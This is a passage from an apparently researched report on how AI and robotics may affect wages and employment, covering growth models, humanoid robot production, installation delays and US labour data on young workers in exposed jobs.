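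Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers are sure to gain. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation by computers, but today's workers already benefit from computers. The imagined group that leaves to work without AI would lose those benefits too and could earn well below present wages, so the argument doesn't rule out a fall from today's pay. Thompson and colleagues add that automation has historically lowered wages when it took over workers' most expert tasks, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is divided.

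Finally, the model assumes that computing capacity will keep growing. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. Graphics processors, which run most AI, kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models far more than more efficient hardware did. If neither chips nor algorithms improve fast enough, people could keep many jobs for a long time because replacing them costs too much.

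### If physical work stays a bottleneck

In Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, physical tasks take far more computation to automate than desk tasks, and some may be impossible to automate. Output is:

Y = D^0.5 × P^0.5

When the elasticity of substitution between desk work and physical work (σ) equals 1, labour always receives half of income if computers do all the desk work and only people can do the physical work. Quadrupling computing capacity doubles output and wages but halves the price of each unit of desk work, so the shares of income going to labour and computers don't change. In this case, the labour share can't fall to zero as long as some physical work still requires people.

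The figure of one half comes from the chosen exponent and from setting σ at 1. The evidence on bottlenecks favours a lower σ. With a lower σ and labour as the only physical input, labour's share of income would rise towards 100 percent as computation became plentiful, while output would approach a ceiling. But workers usually share the income from physical work with the owners of buildings and equipment. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, labour's share is about 35 percent with unlimited AI.

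Bara also gives an example in which computing capacity starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22 percent a year. Replacing an hour of a person's desk work takes 10¹⁴ operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. With a billion hours of labour, automating desk work needs 10²³ operations a year, ten times the starting capacity, and automating physical work needs 10³⁰, 100 million times the starting capacity. Desk work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

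These dates depend heavily on how fast computing capacity grows. If capacity doubled every year, desk work would take 3.3 years to automate and physical work 27. Physical work is ten million times harder to automate, and that difference would then delay it by 23 years instead of 81.

The starting figures have a more serious problem. Bara's introduction gives 10²² as the world's AI capacity per second, but the example uses it as the capacity per year. A year has about 32 million seconds. A billion hours is also the work of only 500,000 people, while the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. Correcting these figures changes the dates completely:

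| Starting figures | Desk work, 22% growth | Physical work, 22% growth | Physical work, yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara's example | 11.5 years | 92 years | 27 years |
| Capacity corrected to a full year | Already automated | 6 years | 1.7 years |
| Also using the world's workforce | Already automated | 50 years | 14 years |

None of these dates is a usable forecast. The last row implies that the computers of 2025 could have done all the world's desk work more than 400 times over. Since they didn't do all of it, either the estimate of 10¹⁴ operations is far too low or something other than computing capacity was holding automation back.

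Computation is an especially poor measure of what automation still lacks for physical work. In the tote test, the robot arm reached only a quarter of human speed even with a person steering it, so more computation for control could not have closed most of that gap. People also have to build better robot hands and record the work that robots are supposed to learn. How long manual workers keep a wage premium therefore depends on how quickly companies can make capable robots, what the robots cost and how many hours a day there is work for them.

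## How long the gap between software and robots may last

Three delays determine how long manual workers could keep a wage premium. Engineers have to make robots that can do the work, factories have to build enough of them, and employers have to install them. The delays overlap, since a company can build a factory while its engineers are still improving the robot. Better AI should shorten all of them, though by very different amounts.

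### Making robots capable

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, leans towards thinking the main problem is their software rather than their hardware. If she is right, the gap could close soon after software becomes good enough to control the robots that factories already make.

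Binder (2026) argues this in more detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so programmers had to specify every motion, which was expensive. Machines that people control remotely have done skilled work, such as handling radioactive material since the late 1940s, building structures under water and performing surgery. Robot hands needn't be perfect either, since amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder adds that an AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs.

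Binder is probably right that better control alone would make some existing hardware worth buying. In the tote test, which is a rough check on this claim, the robot arm was five times as fast with a person steering as with the best model, though a worker was still four times as fast as the steered arm. At the steered speed, the arm could pay for itself in a high-wage warehouse with three shifts, if it were cheap and needed little attention. But moving spoons and towels doesn't take very capable hardware, so the result may not apply to wiring a house.

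Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, doubts that robots' bodies are good enough. He points to clumsy hands, energy use, reliability and the cost of repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal from minor injuries.

Testing also takes time that better software can't entirely remove. To be 95 percent sure that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tries, its makers need about 30,000 tries without a failure. If each try takes five minutes, one robot running nonstop needs 104 days, although 100 robots could finish in about a day. Extra robots help less with measuring wear. Engineers can strain an elbow motor harder than normal to find out sooner whether it will last three years, but they must then estimate how that strain compares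 with ordinary use.

How fast data can be collected depends heavily on the method. Xinhua describes a training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi where 40 robots practise tasks from nine local industries. Once fully running, the centre should produce just over 90 hours of useful training a day. At that rate, it would need about 15 years to match the half a million hours of data that Generalist had by April 2026.

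Some knowledge is hard to record by any method. 潮新闻 notes that experienced workers in a chemical plant can tell what a certain vibration or noise means, which robots can't do yet. Cotra expects companies to train AI on such knowledge wherever that is profitable, and expects later systems to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. That would reduce the need for recordings, but a robot would still have to make the attempts, and some of them would break things.

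### Making enough robots

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies are making. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000 worldwide, and of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

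Many of these robots don't do manual labour. More than 300 made by the market leader, AgiBot, entertain and guide visitors at a theme park, and 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA stores. Denain and Rivière (2026) judge in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that most buyers in April 2026 wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Sales could therefore stall if the robots don't become useful.

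Governments and companies are still planning for larger numbers. A Chinese government programme aims to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026. Zhejiang province wants to produce more than 20,000 a year by 2027. The carmaker BYD is developing a humanoid that it could manufacture and sell, but it denies widely repeated reports that it plans to use 20,000 in its own factories in 2026 (李, 2026, *代号‘尧舜禹’”“年内自用2万台”等消息不实！*).

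In September 2026 the robot maker UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, that can build 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, at a pace of one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so UBTECH could in principle build many more by adding shifts. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) cautions that the ten-minute pace is based on simulation and a very recent factory start-up, and questions how quickly orders will fill the capacity.

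#### Seventeen doublings

Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes about 17 doublings, and the time per doubling varies widely by type of robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, reaching about 16,000 a year, while production of four-legged robots doubled every ten months. The number of industrial robots has grown far more slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million of them in 2025, a little more than double the number seven years earlier.

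| Number of robots doubles every | Years from 10,000 to 1 billion | Comparable growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | Humanoid production, 2022–2025 |
| 10 months | 14 | Four-legged robot production, 2022–2025 |
| 2 years | 33 | None, for illustration |
| 7 years | 116 | Industrial robots in use, to 2025 |

The top row is the least reliable guide because a few hundred robots can become a few thousand without much new factory space or any strain on suppliers. Factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the IFR expects 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 8 percent a year.

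Denain and Rivière compared the parts in a humanoid robot with the world's supply of each to find out what might slow production. Cameras and batteries are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical design needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries.

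Suppose robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and money was no obstacle. Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million is about 0.3 percent of the world's 3.5 billion workers. These estimates leave out the effect of robots helping to build other robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

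Todd (2025) is much more optimistic. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an article for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Todd suggests that converting car plants and other factories could bring output to a billion robots a year within five years. Output would have to grow tenfold every year from the article's starting figure of perhaps 10,000 a year. In the fastest wartime expansion that Denain and Rivière list, American production of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year. The article's cost estimate is easier to believe. If cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of production, as it did for solar power, a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,000 once production had grown a thousandfold.

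### Installing robots in workplaces

Industrial robots have been on sale since the 1960s, yet IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives a world average of 152 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot for every 66 people. South Korea has one for about every nine. Manufacturers elsewhere can buy similar robots, so the difference probably comes from wages, factory size and products.

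This record overstates the delay caused by installation alone, because most of those arms could only repeat a programmed motion and were no use for much of the work. Cotton picking is a better comparison because the machine already worked, and its share of the American harvest still took about sixteen years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

A capable robot might spread faster than that, because it could pay for itself quickly. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person costing $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Even at a quarter of human speed, it would take less than six months, provided it needed no attendant.

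But the robot's price is only part of the cost. Someone has to connect it to the other machines, test it on the site's own products and show that it won't hurt anyone. Xinhua reports that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards makes this more expensive. The Robot Report cites IFR's view that AI-driven autonomy also makes testing and validation much more complex. But IFR says easier programming is already lowering the cost of installation, and better AI should lower it further.

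Lee's experience with delivery robots is a reason for caution. After seeing Starship's small wheeled robots carry lunches around a university, Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits.

The sewing company Aitu expects garment factories to test robots on single steps until 2028 and to start combining several steps on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. Its chief executive thinks robots will need at least ten more years to replace garment workers completely. Aitu sells these robots, so it has little reason to exaggerate how long that will take.

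### Software that plans and people who carry out the work

Until robots are ready, software can take over the planning and leave the physical steps to people. Warehouses have worked this way for years, with software sending instructions to workers' hand-held devices.

The Liuzhou plant applies the same idea to a whole factory. UBTECH and Siemens developed its management system, which schedules orders, distributes materials and monitors quality, according to 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*. Robots unload pallets and carry parts. Final assembly uses collaborative robots, which can work beside people, and power-assisted manipulators, which usually bear a part's weight while a person guides it. That equipment suggests people still do some of the fitting.

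Better AI could extend this arrangement to work that now depends on a skilled person's judgement. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. With good instructions, an inexperienced worker might then need less of a technician's training, but the job would still need somebody's hands. AI planning isn't dependable yet. Binder compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

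Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could be enough to support an AI-run economy with millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the tasks left for people are scattered across many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Robotaxi companies also need people nearby to provide roadside help.

### A yearly doubling or fifty years

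Binder's growth forecast starts from the arrival of an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. It uses 2017 US data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested all it could. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in under two years after allowing for construction time. Today there is little point in building a factory without people to staff it, but an automated economy could manufacture its own workforce. Growth would start slowly, with total production taking several years to double the first time, and factories might even hire more people during the building boom.

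Binder also replies to the bottleneck argument that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The production function gives the same ceiling when σ is close to 0 and everyone can change jobs. If nobody could move, output wouldn't grow at all, so the reply depends on former office workers being able to do whatever manual labour is left.

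Lee thinks there is an under 10 percent chance that AI could sustain itself without any people within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten. But AI would have to mine, make chips and repair power lines to sustain itself, so 50 years isn't Lee's forecast for warehouses or building sites. Lee also estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all of a person's physical abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable ones, which is a closer comparison with Binder.

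The two forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about the robot's body. Binder assumes that machines built from ordinary motors, metal and sensors can do all the work production needs once an AI controls them well. Lee thinks engineers have yet to invent a body that is skilled, durable and cheap enough, and would expect a long wait even if the AI were ready within ten years. Price matters less, because Binder's growth rate hardly changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much. But poor durability could raise the cost of robots by more than that. Replacing them every six months instead of every five years would make them ten times as expensive, and replacing them every week would make them 260 times as expensive.

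Records of how many hours humanoids work between repairs would therefore be better evidence of how long the gap will last than more videos of robots folding towels. If robots with good enough hands can run for years, the remaining delay is mostly the time needed to produce and install them, which Lee estimates at 10 to 20 years and Binder at less. If they keep wearing out within weeks, people could still be doing manual labour decades after software has taken over most desk work.

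## From automated tasks to lost jobs

Machines can take over most of a job's tasks while the number of people in that job rises, or only a few while it falls. What happens depends partly on how much customers buy:

workers = quantity sold / output per worker

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a calculator firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. Suppose new equipment lets each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, one worker can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs. If calculators become cheaper and this attracts enough new customers, the firm hires more workers instead.

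The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. If labour is the whole cost of a calculator and the firm passes on all of the saving, the price falls to a tenth and sales grow by a factor of 10^ε. If demand is inelastic, with ε = 0.5, the firm sells about 32 calculators a day and needs three workers. If demand is elastic, with ε = 1.2, it sells 158 and needs 16. The number of jobs stays the same when ε = 1.

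That dividing line moves if labour is only part of the cost. Suppose half of the old price paid for plastic and chips, which cost the same as before. The price then falls by 45 percent instead of 90. With ε still at 1.2, the firm sells about 20 calculators and needs two workers instead of 16. The elasticity of demand would have to be almost 4 for the firm to keep all ten workers. Land and materials make up much of the price of a house, so faster building work alone may not bring in enough buyers to keep every builder employed.

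### Cloth in America and Britain

Employment in American textile mills grew through the nineteenth century and into the twentieth, then fell for decades, while output per worker rose throughout. Bessen attributes the reversal to demand becoming less elastic. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes and bought many more as the price fell. Once they had plenty of clothes, they bought little more when the price fell further.

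A single straight-line demand curve can produce both the rise and the fall. Suppose labour is the only cost of cloth and a weaver earns $250 a year.

| Price per yard | Yards sold a year | Total spending | Weavers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 10 million | $9 million | 36,000 |
| 50 cents | 50 million | $25 million | 100,000 |
| 10 cents | 90 million | $9 million | 36,000 |

The customers and the technology stay the same throughout. Each 40-cent price cut sells another 40 million yards, but the first cut multiplies sales by five, while the second less than doubles them.

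Mills hired more weavers partly because cloth became cheaper and partly because the population grew. The American population grew about fourteenfold over the nineteenth century, so mills would have sold far more cloth even if each person had bought no more than before. But output per weaver grew even faster, so the number of weavers could rise only because each person also bought more cloth. Foreign competition also caused some of the later job losses at American mills.

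A count of Britain's handloom weavers would not have shown how badly they were doing. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, which summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, explains that spinning machines came first and cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. In 1806, handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers, but by 1820, as power looms spread, they earned 25 percent less. Their real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling.

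Yet the number of handloom weavers didn't start to drop until the 1830s, and they outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833. Many disliked the factories, where conditions were terrible and they would have lost control of their hours. For at least the first two decades of the nineteenth century, the factories also grew too slowly to take many of them, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. The weavers' pay collapsed while they still outnumbered factory workers two to one, so competition among them probably helped drive it down, along with the machines.

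Anyone forecasting from employment alone would have noticed the trouble more than ten years late. The growth in factory jobs also did little to help handloom owners who kept weaving at home.

### What happens to the rest of the job

In the calculator example, output per worker is a simple count, but automation can also change how well people do their remaining tasks. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model a job in which every task has to go well. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. They multiply the quality of all the tasks together to get the value of the job's output, and they assume each task's quality is proportional to the time a worker spends on it.

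Suppose a worker divides a 40-hour week equally between five tasks, and a machine takes over one of them. The worker now has ten hours for each of the other four instead of eight, so each is 25 percent better. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, the value of the output is multiplied by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect.

The machine can even be worse than the person. If it takes over k of n tasks, output rises as long as:

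machine's quality / worker's old quality > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

For one task out of five, the right-hand side is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so a free machine would be worth using even if it were less than half as good as the worker. For four tasks out of five, it is 0.67, because only one task is left to benefit from the extra time.

Most real jobs probably gain much less. Two more hours on a contract may improve it slightly, but eventually extra time doesn't improve it at all. If quality grew only with the square root of time, the same change would raise output by a factor of about 1.6. The gain makes each worker more productive, so the number of jobs still depends on whether customers want more or better work. Gans adds that the effect on pay becomes hard to predict once a firm could plausibly automate the whole job.

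Imas uses the model to argue that the number of tasks in a job matters more than the share a machine can do. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a job's twenty tasks still has to pay someone to do the other nineteen, whereas spending it on the last remaining task saves the whole wage. A commenter on the article points out that, as a result, workers could become more and more valuable until they are suddenly no longer needed.

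For this reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants. The argument works for long-haul trucking if, as Imas says, other people load the truck and handle the logistics. It is weaker for warehouses, because a job can look simple until someone tries to automate it. At Amazon's stowing stations, the robot arm took over only part of a job that seemed to have one task.

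Automation's effect on pay and employment in a job depends on which tasks it takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson distinguish expert tasks, which need specialised knowledge and training, from inexpert ones. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with unusual cases and clients' questions. Fewer people can do that job, so pay can rise while employment falls. When software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, which can lower pay and raise employment.

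A repair worker who follows an AI's instructions through an earpiece would be in the second position. There might be more repair jobs, but an experienced technician would have to compete for them with people who had just started.

### Young workers in exposed desk jobs

The most detailed evidence on which jobs have shrunk since 2023 comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first released in August 2025. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, measured by how much a language model could speed up each occupation's tasks.

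Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

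Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did other young workers. Total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Employment also varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest workers, and almost no difference for those over 40. Working with Claude was associated with slightly more employment for people over 40.

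#### Interest rates and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In a 2026 paper, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling that year, before the release, and argued that interest rates fit the timing better than ChatGPT does.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by comparing each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates with its exposure to AI. Occupations that are more sensitive to rates tend to be less exposed to AI. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to language models. Adjusting for interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 percentage points, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. This is a good reply, but the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data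 and mostly captures goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect of expensive borrowing on a software company.

Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. Perhaps the pandemic harmed young graduates' schooling, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But language models are best at what people learn from books, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

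Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Among young workers, they gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then lost 30. The end of the boom can explain the first 13 points of that loss, which returned them to their pre-pandemic level around November 2022, but not the other 17.

The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Young people have therefore probably lost ground in ordinary office industries, but the 19 percent figure probably doesn't describe the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar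 and Chen (2026) write in their summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the changes.

### Studies that find little effect

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment should rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

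Brookings, an American research institute, reviews several other studies and calls the evidence inconclusive. Using the same household survey, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less in highly exposed occupations than in others. The survey's sample is too small to show much about narrow age groups. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two more papers. Johnston and Makridis found that exposure was associated with higher employment across whole sectors up to 2024. Tucker, however, found fewer early-career hires in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may have started earlier.

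Most of these results can be true together. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hospital isn't unemployed, but is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation. In the ADP sample, exposed jobs made up 57 percent of young people's employment in 2022. The decline in exposed jobs removed about 6 percent of all jobs in the age group, and growth in other occupations replaced about two thirds of that loss.

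Studies disagree more about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in those that used Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. This is the reverse of the ADP result, where employment changed and pay didn't. The largest decline in the Apollo study, 24.3 percent, was among service workers. Pay for low-wage service work had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to slower growth is at least as plausible a cause as AI.

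Employers' announcements are weaker evidence than any of these studies because, as Brookings points out, chief executives would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit that they hired too many people.

### Construction, care, repair and warehousing

Industries that rely on physical work have mostly kept growing. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) gives government payroll figures up to November 2026.

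| Industry | Employees | Change over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 24.0 million | +470,500 (+2.0%) |
| Construction | 8.37 million | +93,000 (+1.1%) |
| Professional and business services | 22.59 million | +197,000 (+0.9%) |
| Manufacturing | 12.7 million | +104,000 (+0.8%) |
| Financial activities | 9.08 million | −103,000 (−1.1%) |
| Information | 2.74 million | −109,000 (−3.8%) |

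Total employment grew by about half a percent in the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It then fell by 6,000 in November, although economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

Each line of the table has causes other than software, although the overall pattern looks like software removing desk jobs while physical work survives. Builders are busy with data centres and factories, while home building has slowed. Higher interest rates eliminated many jobs at mortgage lenders, which count as financial activities. Information companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and Wolf Street notes that many who left now do similar work for employers in other industries. Professional and business services, which include lawyers, accountants and many technology workers, should be among the most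 exposed industries, yet they grew.

Warehousing is the exception among physical industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026) for February reported that employment in transport and warehousing was 157,000, or 2.4 percent, below its peak a year earlier. The industry gained jobs in March, according to the Bureau, and its employment changed little in August. The figures include lorry drivers and couriers, so they can't show whether warehouse robots caused the decline. Employment in "other services", a category that includes repair shops, also changed little in August.

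A shortage of manual workers should raise their pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that average hourly pay for all private employees rose by 3.1 percent in the year to August, compared with 3.8 percent in the year to February. Because this average combines all occupations, it can't show whether builders' pay rose faster than office workers' pay.

An older comparison by occupation gives some support to the idea. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the 35 occupations where Microsoft's Copilot is least useful, most of them manual, with the 38 where it is most useful. Between 2019 and 2024, average pay rose by 25 percent in the first group and 22 percent in the second. Prices rose by about 23 percent over the same years, so neither group's real pay changed much. Nearly all of the first group's gain came in 2023 and 2024, including a 13 percent jump in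 one year. Such a sudden rise may reflect a few unusual occupations more than a general shortage of workers.

Employment rose by 4 percent in occupations where Copilot is most useful and fell by 1 percent in the manual occupations where it is least useful. These figures depend on the starting year, because the pandemic hit in-person work hardest. In 2024, employment grew by 2.4 percent in the manual occupations and fell slightly in those where Copilot is most useful.

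### Exposure rankings for language models and robots

A ranking of jobs by exposure to language models looks almost like the reverse of a ranking by exposure to robots. The best-known study of exposure to language models, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. By that measure, about 19 percent of American workers, most of them in desk jobs, could have at least half their tasks affected.

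Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, instead asked whether machines that companies can already buy could do most or all of a job's physical tasks. Jungco (2026) reports in *Economists Warn* that the firm assessed more than 800 occupations and judged about one in five American jobs highly vulnerable over the next 20 years. The share is around 60 percent in transport and logistics, 51 percent in manufacturing, 47 percent in accommodation and catering, and 40 percent in retail.

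The two figures are both about a fifth by coincidence. One measures time saved on tasks, the other measures the possible loss of whole jobs, and they mostly concern different people.

*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) explains the difference by scoring each task separately on how much thought it takes, how much physical skill it takes, and how far rules restrict the use of AI. Drafting a legal brief takes expert thought and no physical skill, while sorting recycling by hand takes physical skill and no expert thought. Repairing a heating system includes both kinds of task, since diagnosing the fault is mostly thinking and fixing it means working in awkward places.

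Researchers had three language models score 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities from a government database. About 40 percent of paid working time, weighted by its economic value, went to tasks that AI could do, that need no physical presence and that face no professional or legal barrier. Another 20 percent went to tasks kept from AI only by such barriers. These estimates of what language models can do come from language models themselves, though the researchers also checked the scores against human ratings and official records.

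Neither kind of ranking has predicted employment well. The table uses figures from Broady and colleagues. The robot-era forecast is Frey and Osborne's estimate of the probability that each occupation could be automated, and the Copilot score runs from 0 to about 0.5.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot score | Employment, 2019–24 | Average pay, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
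| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% | +22% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | 0.35 | −47% | +28% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% | +22% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 | +9% | +20% |
| Forklift and similar drivers | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% | +26% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% | +25% |
| Roofers' helpers | 0.72 | 0.01 | −42% | +26% |
| Tyre repairers | 0.70 | 0.02 | −4% | +29% |

Telephone jobs collapsed, as both rankings would suggest. Technical writers and proofreaders have the same Copilot score, but employment grew in one occupation and fell by a third in the other. Forklift driving was expected to be among the easiest jobs to automate, yet the number of forklift drivers rose by over a quarter, probably because online shopping needed more warehouses. Employment of roofers' helpers fell sharply although no robots replaced them, so a large fall in employment can have nothing to do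 with machines.

Oxford Economics' estimate has the same weakness as Frey and Osborne's, because it covers what machines might be able to do, not what firms will find worth buying. Nico Palesch, an economist at Oxford Economics, says progress will be gradual. The high figure for transport may be justified, since robotaxis already operate commercially. It is harder to believe that catering will reach its figure within 20 years, because by 2026 robots had managed only parts of cooking a simple meal.

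### Whether desk workers are moving into manual jobs

So far, the data don't show displaced desk workers moving into manual jobs in large numbers. Construction gained 93,000 jobs in the year that finance lost 103,000, but these industry totals don't track individual workers between jobs. Construction firms also employ estimators and accountants, so the jobs gained were not necessarily all manual.

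The ADP records follow individuals as long as they work for firms in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often people switched between more and less exposed occupations. Firms were mainly hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing more staff, so there were few displaced workers to move. That may be changing, because they cite a California study of unemployment claims that found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

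New workers may be adjusting instead, by choosing less exposed occupations. Employment of people in their early twenties grew by 10 percent in these occupations, which include manual labour and care but also some office work. Someone who becomes an electrician at 22 because no software company is hiring is not counted as a displaced programmer. To count such people, researchers would need records that link what each person studied and applied for to the job they took.

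Palesch doubts that a 50-year-old truck driver who loses the job to self-driving software would find other work that is as skilled and pays as well, and expects some of these older drivers to stay unemployed for the rest of their lives. If software has also reduced the number of office jobs by then, drivers who can't find other manual work will have even fewer options.

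## Supervision, maintenance and administration after production is automated

Some workers whose production tasks disappear may find jobs running the machines. Even a lights-out factory, whose machines can work for a time with nobody on the floor, employs people. According to Machine Design's *Barely There*, few manufacturers have automated production from end to end. One of them is Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots have been building other robots since 2001, at about 50 a day. An encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, gives the longest unsupervised run as 30 days, enough time to build about 1,500 robots. Fanuc still needs people to order parts, sell the robots and repair the machines.

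### A day at a shaver factory

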